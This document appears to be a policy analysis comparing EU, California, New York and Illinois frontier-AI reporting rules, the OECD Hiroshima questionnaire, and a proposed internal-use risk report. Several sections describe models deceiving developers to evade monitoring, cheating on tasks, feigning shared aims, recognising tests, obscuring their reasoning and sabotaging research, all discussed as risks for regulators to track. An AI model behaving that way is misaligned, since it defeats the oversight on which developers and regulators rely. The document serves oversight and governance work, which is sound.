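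### What the reports must contain

The next table compares the information each regime requires about a single model. In the EU, some of this information goes in the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires developers to keep and give to the AI Office on request. The state entries on risks, evaluators and safeguards apply only to large developers.

| Information | European Union | California | New York | Illinois | Status |
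|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by all |
| Types of output, such as text or images | Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by all |
| Intended uses | Technical documentation and model report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by all |
| Restrictions on use | Technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by all |
| Risk assessments and their results | Model report, in detail | Summary | Summary | Summary | Shared by all |
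| Involvement of outside evaluators | Model report | Summary | Summary | Summary | Shared by all |
| Safeguards and other steps under the safety framework | Model report, in detail | Summary | Summary | Summary | Shared by all |
| Developer's website and a way for the public to contact it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by some |
| Languages the model supports | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared by some |
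| Risk summaries in a machine-readable format | No | No | No | Yes | Unique to Illinois |
| Architecture, training method and training data | Model report and technical documentation | No | No | No | Unique to the EU |
| Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and when that reasoning would no longer hold | Model report | No | No | No | Unique to the EU |
| The principles the model should follow, and its system prompt | Model report | No | No | No | Unique to the EU |
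| Samples of the model's inputs and outputs in tests | Model report | No | No | No | Unique to the EU |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Model report | No | No | No | Unique to the EU |

Seven of the fifteen rows are common to all four regimes, including the most important ones, on risks, tests and safeguards. But the same row can require a paragraph under one regime and a chapter under another.

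Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people without scientific training make a dangerous pathogen. For the states, it could report that it ran the test, that the model stayed below the developer's own danger threshold, and that an outside laboratory took part. The AI Office would also expect a description of the method, samples of the model's output, and an explanation of how large the safety margin is. A reader at the AI Office could use these details to question the result, which a reader in California could hardly do from the state report alone.

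A common core could therefore be based on either the states' summaries or the European model report. All four governments could accept the summaries almost at once, but the European Union would need a long list of additions. The European report would give American readers much more information, but the states would have to demand more than their legislatures have so far agreed to. IOSCO faced the same choice and preferred what it called a "high common denominator".

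The state laws' requirements for safety frameworks are even more alike. All three require large developers to cover the same subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, decide whether to release a model, protect it from theft and respond to incidents. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" each one. A framework written for New York should satisfy the other two laws, though New York's wording may lead to disputes about how much detail is enough.

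The states also agree on liability, which had divided Britain, the United States and two Canadian provinces in the 1980s. Each state prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but provides a defence for statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. Lawyers who approve a statement for one state therefore have little reason to change it for another.

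### The same event under different definitions

The regimes agree less on which dangers count. The states define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

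The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess four risks: those same weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the state list, although the Code's cyber category is not limited to attacks that a model carries out alone. The state laws have no counterpart to manipulation, so a developer whose model could mislead millions of voters would have to assess that risk fully under the Code but could omit it from an American transparency report.

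These definitions determine which incidents developers must report. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, a European signatory has five days to tell the AI Office. The states treat the theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. However, they require a report if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Kodama and Chen list no separate European category for such deception.

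The deadlines differ too. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief. All three shorten the period to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has its own template for these reports.

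A developer can meet all the deadlines by reporting everywhere within the shortest one that applies. The definitions are harder to deal with because the developer has to decide separately under each law whether an event qualifies.

### An example: one model released in four places

Larkfield is a fictional developer with annual revenue of $4 billion. It is privately owned, has signed the Safety and Security chapter of the Code, and trained its new model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It releases the model in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois on the same day in March 2028, when all the duties in the present texts will apply. Over the first year it owes the following documents:

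| Document | Required by | What Larkfield can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All four | One text, with added European material on manipulation and on the thieves its security should stop |
| Full model report | EU | Larkfield writes it once and draws on it for the public reports |
| Public summary of the model report | EU | The system card could serve |
| Transparency report | California, New York, Illinois | One system card, with its risk summaries also in machine-readable form for Illinois |
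| Technical documentation | EU | The description of the model, its uses and its tests |
| Public summary of training data | EU | Little |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | California, New York, Illinois | One text each quarter |
| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | The list of owners and contacts, but not the local office addresses |
| Independent audit report | Illinois | None, because an outside auditor writes it |

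Larkfield must provide 17 documents if we count each jurisdiction separately and count the quarterly summary once for each state. It can meet these duties with nine texts, including the auditor's report and two slightly different disclosure statements. The count excludes incident reports, later updates, its copyright policy, and the information it must give businesses that build on the model.

All three states accept the required information as part of a larger document and mention system cards by name. Larkfield can therefore publish a single card that opens with the release date, languages, uses and restrictions, followed by chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For the European model report, Larkfield expands these chapters and adds its reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the samples from its tests and a chapter on manipulation.

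In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply in California and New York to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the annual audit. Only Illinois, of the three states, requires an audit. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and Latham & Watkins warns that few firms may qualify at first.

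European signatories also generally have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model itself, unless it is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find qualified experts. The Illinois auditor instead checks whether Larkfield did what the law and its own framework require. One firm might do both jobs, but neither report would replace the other.

The example also shows that a common template would add little among the three states, which nearly have one already through copying. Agreeing with the European Union on the depth of the risk chapters would save more work. A jointly managed text would also help the states stay aligned. New York's office may add reporting requirements by regulation, and both it and the Illinois agency must recommend any updates to their laws in annual reports, starting in January 2028 for New York and January 2029 for Illinois. They need not consult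 each other on any of this, and the SEC's changes to Form 20-F show how quickly versions of a shared text can diverge without consultation.

### Does one regime accept a report written for another?

None of the four regimes accepts a report simply because another has, so they lack what securities regulators call mutual recognition. The state provisions on system cards come close because they allow a common template. A developer can publish a document it wrote for the EU or California and use it in New York. But the developer complies only if the document contains everything New York requires, and New York's attorney general can judge that independently.

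In California and New York, a developer may meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal rule's incident reporting requirements must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and the rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. In New York, a developer that chooses this route must send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to the federal authorities. These provisions replace only the incident reports, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as broad safe harbours. A developer would still owe both states its safety framework and transparency reports.

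Illinois goes further than the other two states by allowing a developer that follows a designated federal rule to count as complying with the whole Act, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Unlike them, it also requires that the federal rule mandate independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Act instructs the state's agency to designate one or more such federal rules, although no existing federal rule clearly qualifies.

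These provisions recognise another government's rules but do not rely on its judgement of whether a developer has complied. If a developer chooses the federal route and breaks the federal rule, it also violates the state law, and the state can still act. This is more cautious than the US-Canadian securities scheme, under which the SEC relied on Canadian approvals.

No state accepts another state's reports in this way, and none accepts European ones. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, proposed to treat developers as compliant if they agreed to be bound by European safety and security requirements. SB 315 has no such clause, and its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, as New York's do.

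In the EU, a developer that has not signed the Code could submit its California framework as part of its explanation of how it complies with the AI Act. The Commission would treat the framework as evidence and assess whether its measures were adequate. The developer would still have to fill any gaps.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has not replaced the state laws. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as potential prime targets.

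An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House also recommended that Congress adopt a light national framework to override state laws the administration considered burdensome. The administration's attitude changed somewhat in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered requiring a government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June created only a voluntary arrangement through which companies can give the government early access. This arrangement does not include the audits that Illinois requires of a federal substitute.

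When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The federal position had not obviously changed by November, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the federal government as still grappling with these questions. The report presents California's law as an experiment that could inform federal policy.

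If a federal statute replaced the state laws, the federal government and the EU could negotiate a common template directly, as national securities regulators did. A statute based on SB 53 would keep the seven shared rows of the table, but one that overrode the state laws without requiring reports would leave no American reporting rules on which to base a common template with the EU.

### Agreement on methods, disagreement on scope

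The CSIS study compared nine frameworks: California's SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, the New York and Illinois laws, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the European Code, the commitments that leading AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It did not include the voluntary Hiroshima reporting framework.

CSIS found four recurring measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks. Most of the regulatory frameworks also require security measures and protect employees who report problems. They differ more on outside evaluation. Earlier versions of the New York and California laws required it, but both states dropped this, while Illinois kept its audit requirement.

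According to CSIS, the frameworks were similar in how they governed a model but differed in what they governed. They differed on which companies have duties, how large a model must be, which risks count and how severe the harm must be. The European regime covered more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

The summary fits the four legal texts well, but some details in the study are wrong. It gives a 15-day reporting period for most incidents in Illinois, but the enacted law allows 72 hours. It also says SB 53 covers only developers with at least $500 million in revenue and starts in January 2027. In fact, smaller frontier developers also have duties under SB 53, and the law took effect in January 2026. These errors don't affect the study's main finding, but they show how hard it is to keep track of several similar laws that change at different times.

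CSIS thinks the texts agree because they developed together, with many of the same people working on them, and not simply because Europe exported its rules. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another European working group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. The same few companies also lobbied in all of these jurisdictions.

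A network of experts supports the AI texts, but there is no equivalent of IOSCO's standing committee, so nobody is responsible for keeping the wording aligned. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a "minimum common denominator", the opposite of IOSCO's stated aim. A template that only recorded the present agreement would therefore be easy to adopt but would require little of the leading developers, most of whom already follow many of these practices.

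### How much published reports differ

Similar laws may still produce very different reports. The New York legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason for acting. It found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them provided "consistent and sufficient" information.

Two assessments that CSIS cites reach similar conclusions. The 2025 AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, so a reader could compare only those three on that subject. Project Midas's Seoul Commitment Tracker graded companies on how well they kept their 2024 promises. Anthropic received a B-minus, and the other leading developers received a C or worse.

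Both suggest that the differences are large, but they are indirect evidence for a common template. They grade companies' safety practices as well as their publications, so a poor grade may mean that a company did little testing or that it did the testing but published little about it. Neither compares reports with what the four regimes now require. The 2025 index also predates SB 53, so it can't show whether a legal duty makes reports more alike.

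In a third, more encouraging study, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' safety frameworks with the European Code in 2025 and found a great deal of alignment, according to CSIS. Companies may therefore describe similar procedures in their frameworks but disclose very different amounts about how a particular model performed.

The state laws will probably do more to reduce differences in whether developers report their testing than differences in how they measure danger. They require each large developer to report on serious risks, so a company that stays silent about testing will be easier to identify. But each developer defines its own danger thresholds and chooses its own tests. Suppose one company reports that its model answered 40 per cent of the questions on a virology test, and another reports only that its model remained below "level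 3". Both could satisfy a duty to summarise results, but nobody could tell from the reports which model was more dangerous.

The 1998 standards had a similar gap on accounting, but host countries had their own accounting rules to apply. The state AI laws let the reporting company choose the measure. The Code doesn't prescribe a single set of tests either, but it gives European regulators more material to question the company's choice, including the developer's methods and test samples.

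## The Hiroshima reporting framework: a common AI template without legal force

Governments have already agreed on one set of questions for AI companies in different countries, and 44 organisations had answered them by the end of November 2026. The questions originated in the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, collects and publishes the answers. Companies take part voluntarily, and the OECD does not check whether their answers are true. Neither the EU nor the three American states accept the answers in place of a required report. The questions cover how an organisation manages AI in general rather than any one model.

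### From a summit to a questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), G7 ministers adopted a policy framework that December and their leaders endorsed it. The policy framework contains broad principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, and a more detailed code of conduct for developers.

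The code encourages developers to take 11 actions. They should look for risks before release, watch for misuse afterwards, protect their models from theft and adopt a risk management policy. They should publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and help users recognise AI-generated content. The remaining actions are to protect personal data and intellectual property, support technical standards, fund safety research, and work on global problems such as climate change.

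The G7 still had no way of knowing whether a company that endorsed the code was following it. In March 2024 its ministers committed to monitoring the code with the OECD's help, and the OECD drafted a questionnaire. Between 9 July and 6 September, 20 organisations from 10 countries tested the draft, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. The OECD then planned to compare the draft with existing reporting schemes and remove duplication where possible. It launched the finished version in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

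### What the OECD asks

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks, tests its systems and uses outside experts |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | What it does about the risks it finds, and how it protects its models, personal data and copyrighted material |
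| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it publishes reports on its systems, what these contain, and what it discloses about training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | How it sets policies, trains staff, records incidents and tells others about them |
| 5. Content authentication | 2 | How it tells users that they are dealing with AI, and whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
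| 6. Research and investment | 4 | Its research on safety, bias, and social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | Its work on education and on the UN Sustainable Development Goals |

Most of the questions are open. The first is how an organisation chooses to "define and/or classify different types of risks related to AI". Another is "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" A company could answer both fully without naming a model. In the third section, the OECD asks whether a company's public documents include test results, but it does not ask for the results themselves, so a completed report may not show whether a particular model can help build a biological weapon.

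A completed questionnaire is therefore closer to a safety framework than to a model report, though it covers subjects that a safety framework normally omits, such as digital literacy. Bogen and colleagues see this broad scope as the reporting framework's particular contribution, since documents about a single model may not explain how the company makes its decisions.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to answer every question and attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that no answer is missing and that any links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its report or for knowingly giving wrong information, but it would usually depend on a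 journalist, researcher or employee to discover the problem.

### The first reports

The OECD had published 19 reports by the end of April 2025, and TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology company, added the twentieth on 28 May. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's official analysis, appeared in September and covers these 20 reports. Five more organisations filed between October and December, bringing the total to 25. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page now describes all 25 as analysed in the 2025 study, but this cannot be right because the last five came out after the study.

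The first group included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues examined the 24 reports available in late November 2025 and counted nine organisations from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten.

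The OECD published its early findings on the first 19 reports in *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Larger companies tended to write about risks to society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones wrote about risks in their own industry. All the companies described several layers of protection, and secure testing environments were standard. Only a few large technology companies had adopted watermarks or similar ways of verifying AI-generated content. Companies that sell to consumers often published detailed reports on their models, but those that sell to other businesses often shared such information only with their clients. Disclosure about training data was inconsistent.

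A reader of the reports can therefore usually see whether a company claims to have a practice, such as testing by outside experts, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly the company carries it out or whether it does so for every model. Hersey (2025) attributed the wide variation in answers partly to the unstructured questionnaire in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment for the news service MLex.

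Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with material on specific models, and one wrote mainly about particular models. Eight wrote as developers of AI and six as users of it, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. If a report does not mention a safeguard, the company may lack it, may consider it the job of whoever built the model, or may have written a short report.

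Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the participants and proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but met with objections. The objections are reasonable as long as the reports differ this much in scope, because a score would partly measure how each company had interpreted the questions. Without scores, readers who want to compare the reports have to do it themselves.

### Two answers to the same question

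The OECD published reports from Anthropic and OpenAI on the evening of 15 April 2025. Both companies develop frontier models and received the same 39 questions, so their reports should be among the easiest to compare.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the first question, about classifying risks, in several paragraphs. OpenAI explains that under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further. The report then lists eight kinds of risk, including help with biological attacks, loss of privacy, and bias, and sorts risks into those OpenAI can accept, those it must reduce, and those serious enough to require a redesign or to make it avoid the activity.

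Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in a single sentence, which directs the reader to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's online Transparency Hub. There, Anthropic explains that it has set capability thresholds, each with a required level of security and safeguards. The two companies therefore handle catastrophic risks in broadly similar ways, but a reader would not learn this from the OECD's website alone.

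The answers about testing follow the same pattern. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to make GPT-4o misbehave before its release. Anthropic refers the reader to another section of its hub. OpenAI's answer is more informative, but its best evidence covers only one model and does not show whether later models were tested the same way.

Only one question in the first section, on whether the company uses incident reports to help identify risks, has a fixed choice of answers. Both companies answered yes. Their answers are fully comparable but do not distinguish the companies.

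Anthropic answered a few questions directly, including those on staff training and on telling users that they are talking to an AI system, and the OECD allows links, so Anthropic did not evade the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the organisations used links extensively. A company that has made several voluntary commitments can save a lot of work by keeping one web page for all of them.

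After filing its report, a company can change the web pages that the report cites. Many answers in Anthropic's 2025 report refer readers to its *Voluntary commitments* page. By July 2026 that page discussed Anthropic's compliance with California's SB 53, which became law five months after Anthropic filed the report. Someone who opened the report that summer would have reached the newer text, and the report did not show what Anthropic had originally told the OECD. By contrast, when a company filing Form F-3 referred to its latest Form 20-F, the SEC already had that form on file.

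### Version 2.0

Participants had asked for structured answers, clearer guidance, and separate questions for developers and users of AI. Participation had also been low. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business press, described the first year's 25 reports as a modest result for a G7-backed initiative. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries.

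The new version keeps the seven themes but separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with a written explanation. The OECD also added questions on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Organisations can now refer to tools in the OECD's online catalogue.

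Much of this was meant to help small and medium-sized businesses take part. That is a sensible aim for a general survey of AI governance, but it does little for a government that wants to compare frontier developers. A question that a ten-person company can answer quickly is unlikely to reveal how a frontier developer decides that a model is safe enough to release. Separating the roles should help, because the OECD can now ask model developers for more information without burdening everyone else.

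The OECD listed 35 reports under version 2.0 on 30 November 2026. Ten came from France, which had none in the first round but held the G7 presidency when the OECD launched the new version in Paris. Sixteen of the original 25 organisations had submitted a second report, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and apparently Google. The Canadian developer Cohere had filed for the first time.

| Developer | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (by 30 November 2026) |
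|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed | Filed |
| OpenAI | Filed | Filed |
| Microsoft | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Apparently filed |
| Amazon | Filed | Pledged but not filed |
| Cohere | Not filed | Filed |
| Mistral AI | Not filed | Pledged but not filed |
| Meta | Not filed | Not filed |
| xAI | Not filed | Not filed |

More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had done so six months later. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others may simply be late. No Chinese developer has filed in either round, and companies based in China appear to be ineligible. To file, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

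The OECD had planned to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026, but had not published that analysis by the beginning of December. *Inside AI risk management*, the OECD's 23 November blog post introducing the first 31 reports, gives a new cut-off date of 15 January 2027.

A second post, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, gives some idea of the information the new questions can produce. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model.

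The last figure is useful because it points to a specific weakness that many organisations may share. The early findings from 2025 were mostly phrases such as "most organisations" or "several companies". But each organisation counts equally in these totals, and one of the 31 is a tiny business that checks what each AI tool could do without human action. Readers can learn little about Anthropic or OpenAI from the totals. A company that reports a practice may also carry it out well or badly.

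### The case for a voluntary framework

Supporters of the framework can point to its broad political backing. Bogen and colleagues report that 57 countries and one region have joined a group supporting the Hiroshima process. The questions are the same wherever a company is based, and an official in a country with no AI reporting law can read the company's answers in full. Under the European code, only the AI Office receives the full model report.

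The OECD also has staff who can revise the questionnaire. They replaced it after about 15 months in response to complaints from people who had used it, and added questions on a technology that had become more important. IOSCO never revised its 1998 standards in this way.

Participating companies told the OECD that completing the questionnaire helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of the software company Salesforce argues that a common language is needed because national rules define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce helped to develop the second version, so she writes as a committed participant, but national rules do differ in the ways she describes.

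The questions also overlap with binding law. In June 2026 researchers at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the questions concerned matters that the European rules also cover, and that 58 per cent of those, or about 46 per cent of all the questions, had strong or partial alignment with the rules. There may be large differences in detail where alignment is only partial. Even so, the overlap suggests that a negotiator who wanted common wording for governance questions would have a starting point.

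### The case against it

The framework has no legal basis, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech noted in *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025). Meta and xAI can decline to take part without penalty, and any company that expects its answers to look poor has good reason to decline too. The reports may therefore make the industry look better than it is, even if each one is honest. The OECD's rules call for a new report at least every 12 months, but as of 30 November 2026, nine of the first 25 organisations had gone more than a year without filing one. One of the nine was TELUS Digital, whose parent company did file again.

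Nobody tests the answers either, so two years of polished reports would not show that the companies had done what they described. The OECD states in its disclaimer that listing an organisation neither endorses its practices nor certifies that it complies with the code. But a customer who sees a company's name and logo on an OECD webpage may still assume that someone has checked its claims.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the intended audience also limits the framework's value. A regulator, a corporate customer and a rival company would each want different details from the same answer. A company that does not know which of them will read its report has little reason to add to what it already publishes. This may help explain why Anthropic relied so heavily on links.

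For a company that operates in several countries, the report's most important weakness is that it doesn't replace any other document. The OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks. Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, needed nine texts for its first year, and completing the Hiroshima questionnaire would bring the total to ten. Larkfield could copy much of the tenth from the others, but the questionnaire would not reduce the work on those nine.

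However many governments support a common template, it therefore reduces a company's work only if at least one of them accepts the answers under its own law. The European comparison predicts that companies will reuse the material they prepare for the EU in their Hiroshima reports. For now, the required European report makes the voluntary one easier to write, but starting with the voluntary one does not reduce a company's obligations to the AI Office.

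## A proposed internal-use risk report written for three laws at once

The Hiroshima questionnaire gives developers another document to complete without replacing any. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a common report that could replace several, on the narrower subject of a developer's internal use of its own models. The report is designed to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for developers' evaluation and safety teams. Illinois has since passed a law requiring a similar summary, so the same report would probably be useful there too.

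### Why internal use needs its own report

Developers usually test and improve a new model internally for weeks or months before they release it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement.

An internal model can be riskier than any model the public can use, because it may be more capable, have wider access to the company's systems, or have fewer safety filters. Some developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which rarely refuse a request, for their own testers. Developers also use internal models as agents that write code and help with AI research. Delaney and colleagues worry about sabotage of that research, catastrophic misuse of a model, and theft of its weights.

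The states' public transparency reports don't cover this period. New York's Act, for example, requires one only when a developer makes a model available to a third party, and access given mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. Until then, New York's regulator would rely mostly on the quarterly summaries of internal risk.

### When a report is due

Under the guide, a developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than any system it has released. The risk could be higher because the system is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes its behaviour harder to trust. Fixing a bug or adding a single tool would not normally matter.

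If the system poses a higher risk, the developer checks whether its last safety case still holds. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A developer that has never written one must write one. If a new model or a serious incident has undermined much of the argument, the developer sends regulators a full update within 14 days. If only part of the argument has changed, it sends a shorter update within the same period. Otherwise it reports once three months have passed since its last report, which it may largely repeat.

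The 14-day limit would make a large difference in a case like Mythos Preview. Suppose a developer sends its quarterly summary, starts using a new model the next day, and announces the model six weeks later. On a purely quarterly schedule, regulators would receive the next summary about seven weeks after the announcement, whereas under the guide they would receive a report about four weeks before it.

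The quarterly report is still useful because internal models change constantly. If Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, gave a model one new tool every week, no single tool would require an update, but after three months the model would have about 13 new tools, and Larkfield might need a new safety case for the system as a whole.

### What the report covers

Delaney and colleagues divide the risks by who causes the harm. In autonomous misbehaviour, the model takes harmful actions that nobody told it to take. In an insider threat, an employee or contractor misuses, steals or maliciously alters a model. For each risk, the developer examines means, motive and opportunity, three factors that the guide takes from forthcoming work by METR.

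| | Autonomous misbehaviour | Insider threat |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could it cause the harm? | The model's scores on difficult tests, its contribution to the company's research, and its ability to recognise a test or avoid monitoring | How much more the internal model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than public models do, and how reliably it refuses harmful requests |
| Motive: is it inclined to? | The model's behaviour when it appears to be unmonitored, cases of cheating on tasks, and worrying incidents during internal use | Background checks, breaches of security rules, and the number of people flagged as a concern |
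| Opportunity: could it do so undetected? | The systems the model can change, the human review of its work, and the results of tests of the monitoring | The number of people with each type of access, the logging of their use, and any security breaches |

A report that relied on only one row would be fragile. Arguments about means weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity depend on controls that can fail, so the developer should test those controls regularly. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because very capable models with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is also hard to measure, since models sometimes only pretend to share their developer's aims.

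Under the guide, a developer has to argue that internal use of a model adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. This standard is practical, but if public models become more dangerous, an internal model can become more dangerous too and still meet it.

Developers should also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, acknowledge uncertainty and explain why they left out any evidence. When METR assessed GPT-5, for example, it said the model's limited ability to act independently made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. Without such an explanation, a regulator could not tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment.

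Details of insider protections go into a separate confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit them. New York's office must limit access to the reports to authorised staff, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. A summary of SB 53 on the legislation-tracking site Plural Policy describes a similar confidential channel and exemption in California. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, so a developer can't assume that only one agency will read them.

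### From three legal texts to one list

The two state laws were easy to combine. New York amended its law shortly before the guide appeared, and the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendments could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. The European text is less similar, for example in its rules on a model that evades human oversight.

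California's law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a large developer's safety framework to address internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". New York's law uses the same phrase. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) instead requires a developer to tell the AI Office about developments that materially change the risks. One example is information about whether safeguards still work, such as evidence that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read.

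The guide covers both under "covert capabilities". A developer reports how much of the model's reasoning people can read, whether training has made that reasoning harder to monitor, and how accurately it reflects what the model is doing. The state laws name a danger and the European text gives an example of evidence about it, so an official in any of the three places could use the same answer.

Other parts of the laws differ more:

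| | California and New York | European Code | The guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models with systemic risk, once they go on the market | Internal systems riskier than any the developer has released |
| Timing | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | By release, after material changes, and generally every six months for a developer's most capable models | Within 14 days if the safety case no longer holds, and otherwise every three months |
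| Reasoning | A summary of any risk assessment | A detailed justification for accepting the risks | A safety case with the strongest counterarguments |
| Test details | None specified | Methods, scoring, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Methods, prompts and scoring, in a technical annex |

Delaney and colleagues follow the states on regular timing and stay close to the Code on reasoning and test details. Their 14-day limit is stricter than any in the three texts. The Code gives a developer a "reasonable amount of time" to complete an update, then five business days to give it to the AI Office. The guide does not list the Code's random samples, so a developer that has signed the Code would have to add them.

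Some differences between the laws remain. A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may pose no more risk than the developer's public models, in which case the developer could stop at the guide's first question. SB 53 would still apply, so Delaney and colleagues advise sending at least a brief report. Each law also has its own deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer that wants to report less often than every three months can set another reasonable schedule itself in California, but in New York it needs the agreement of the state's office. Reporting quarterly avoids this problem.

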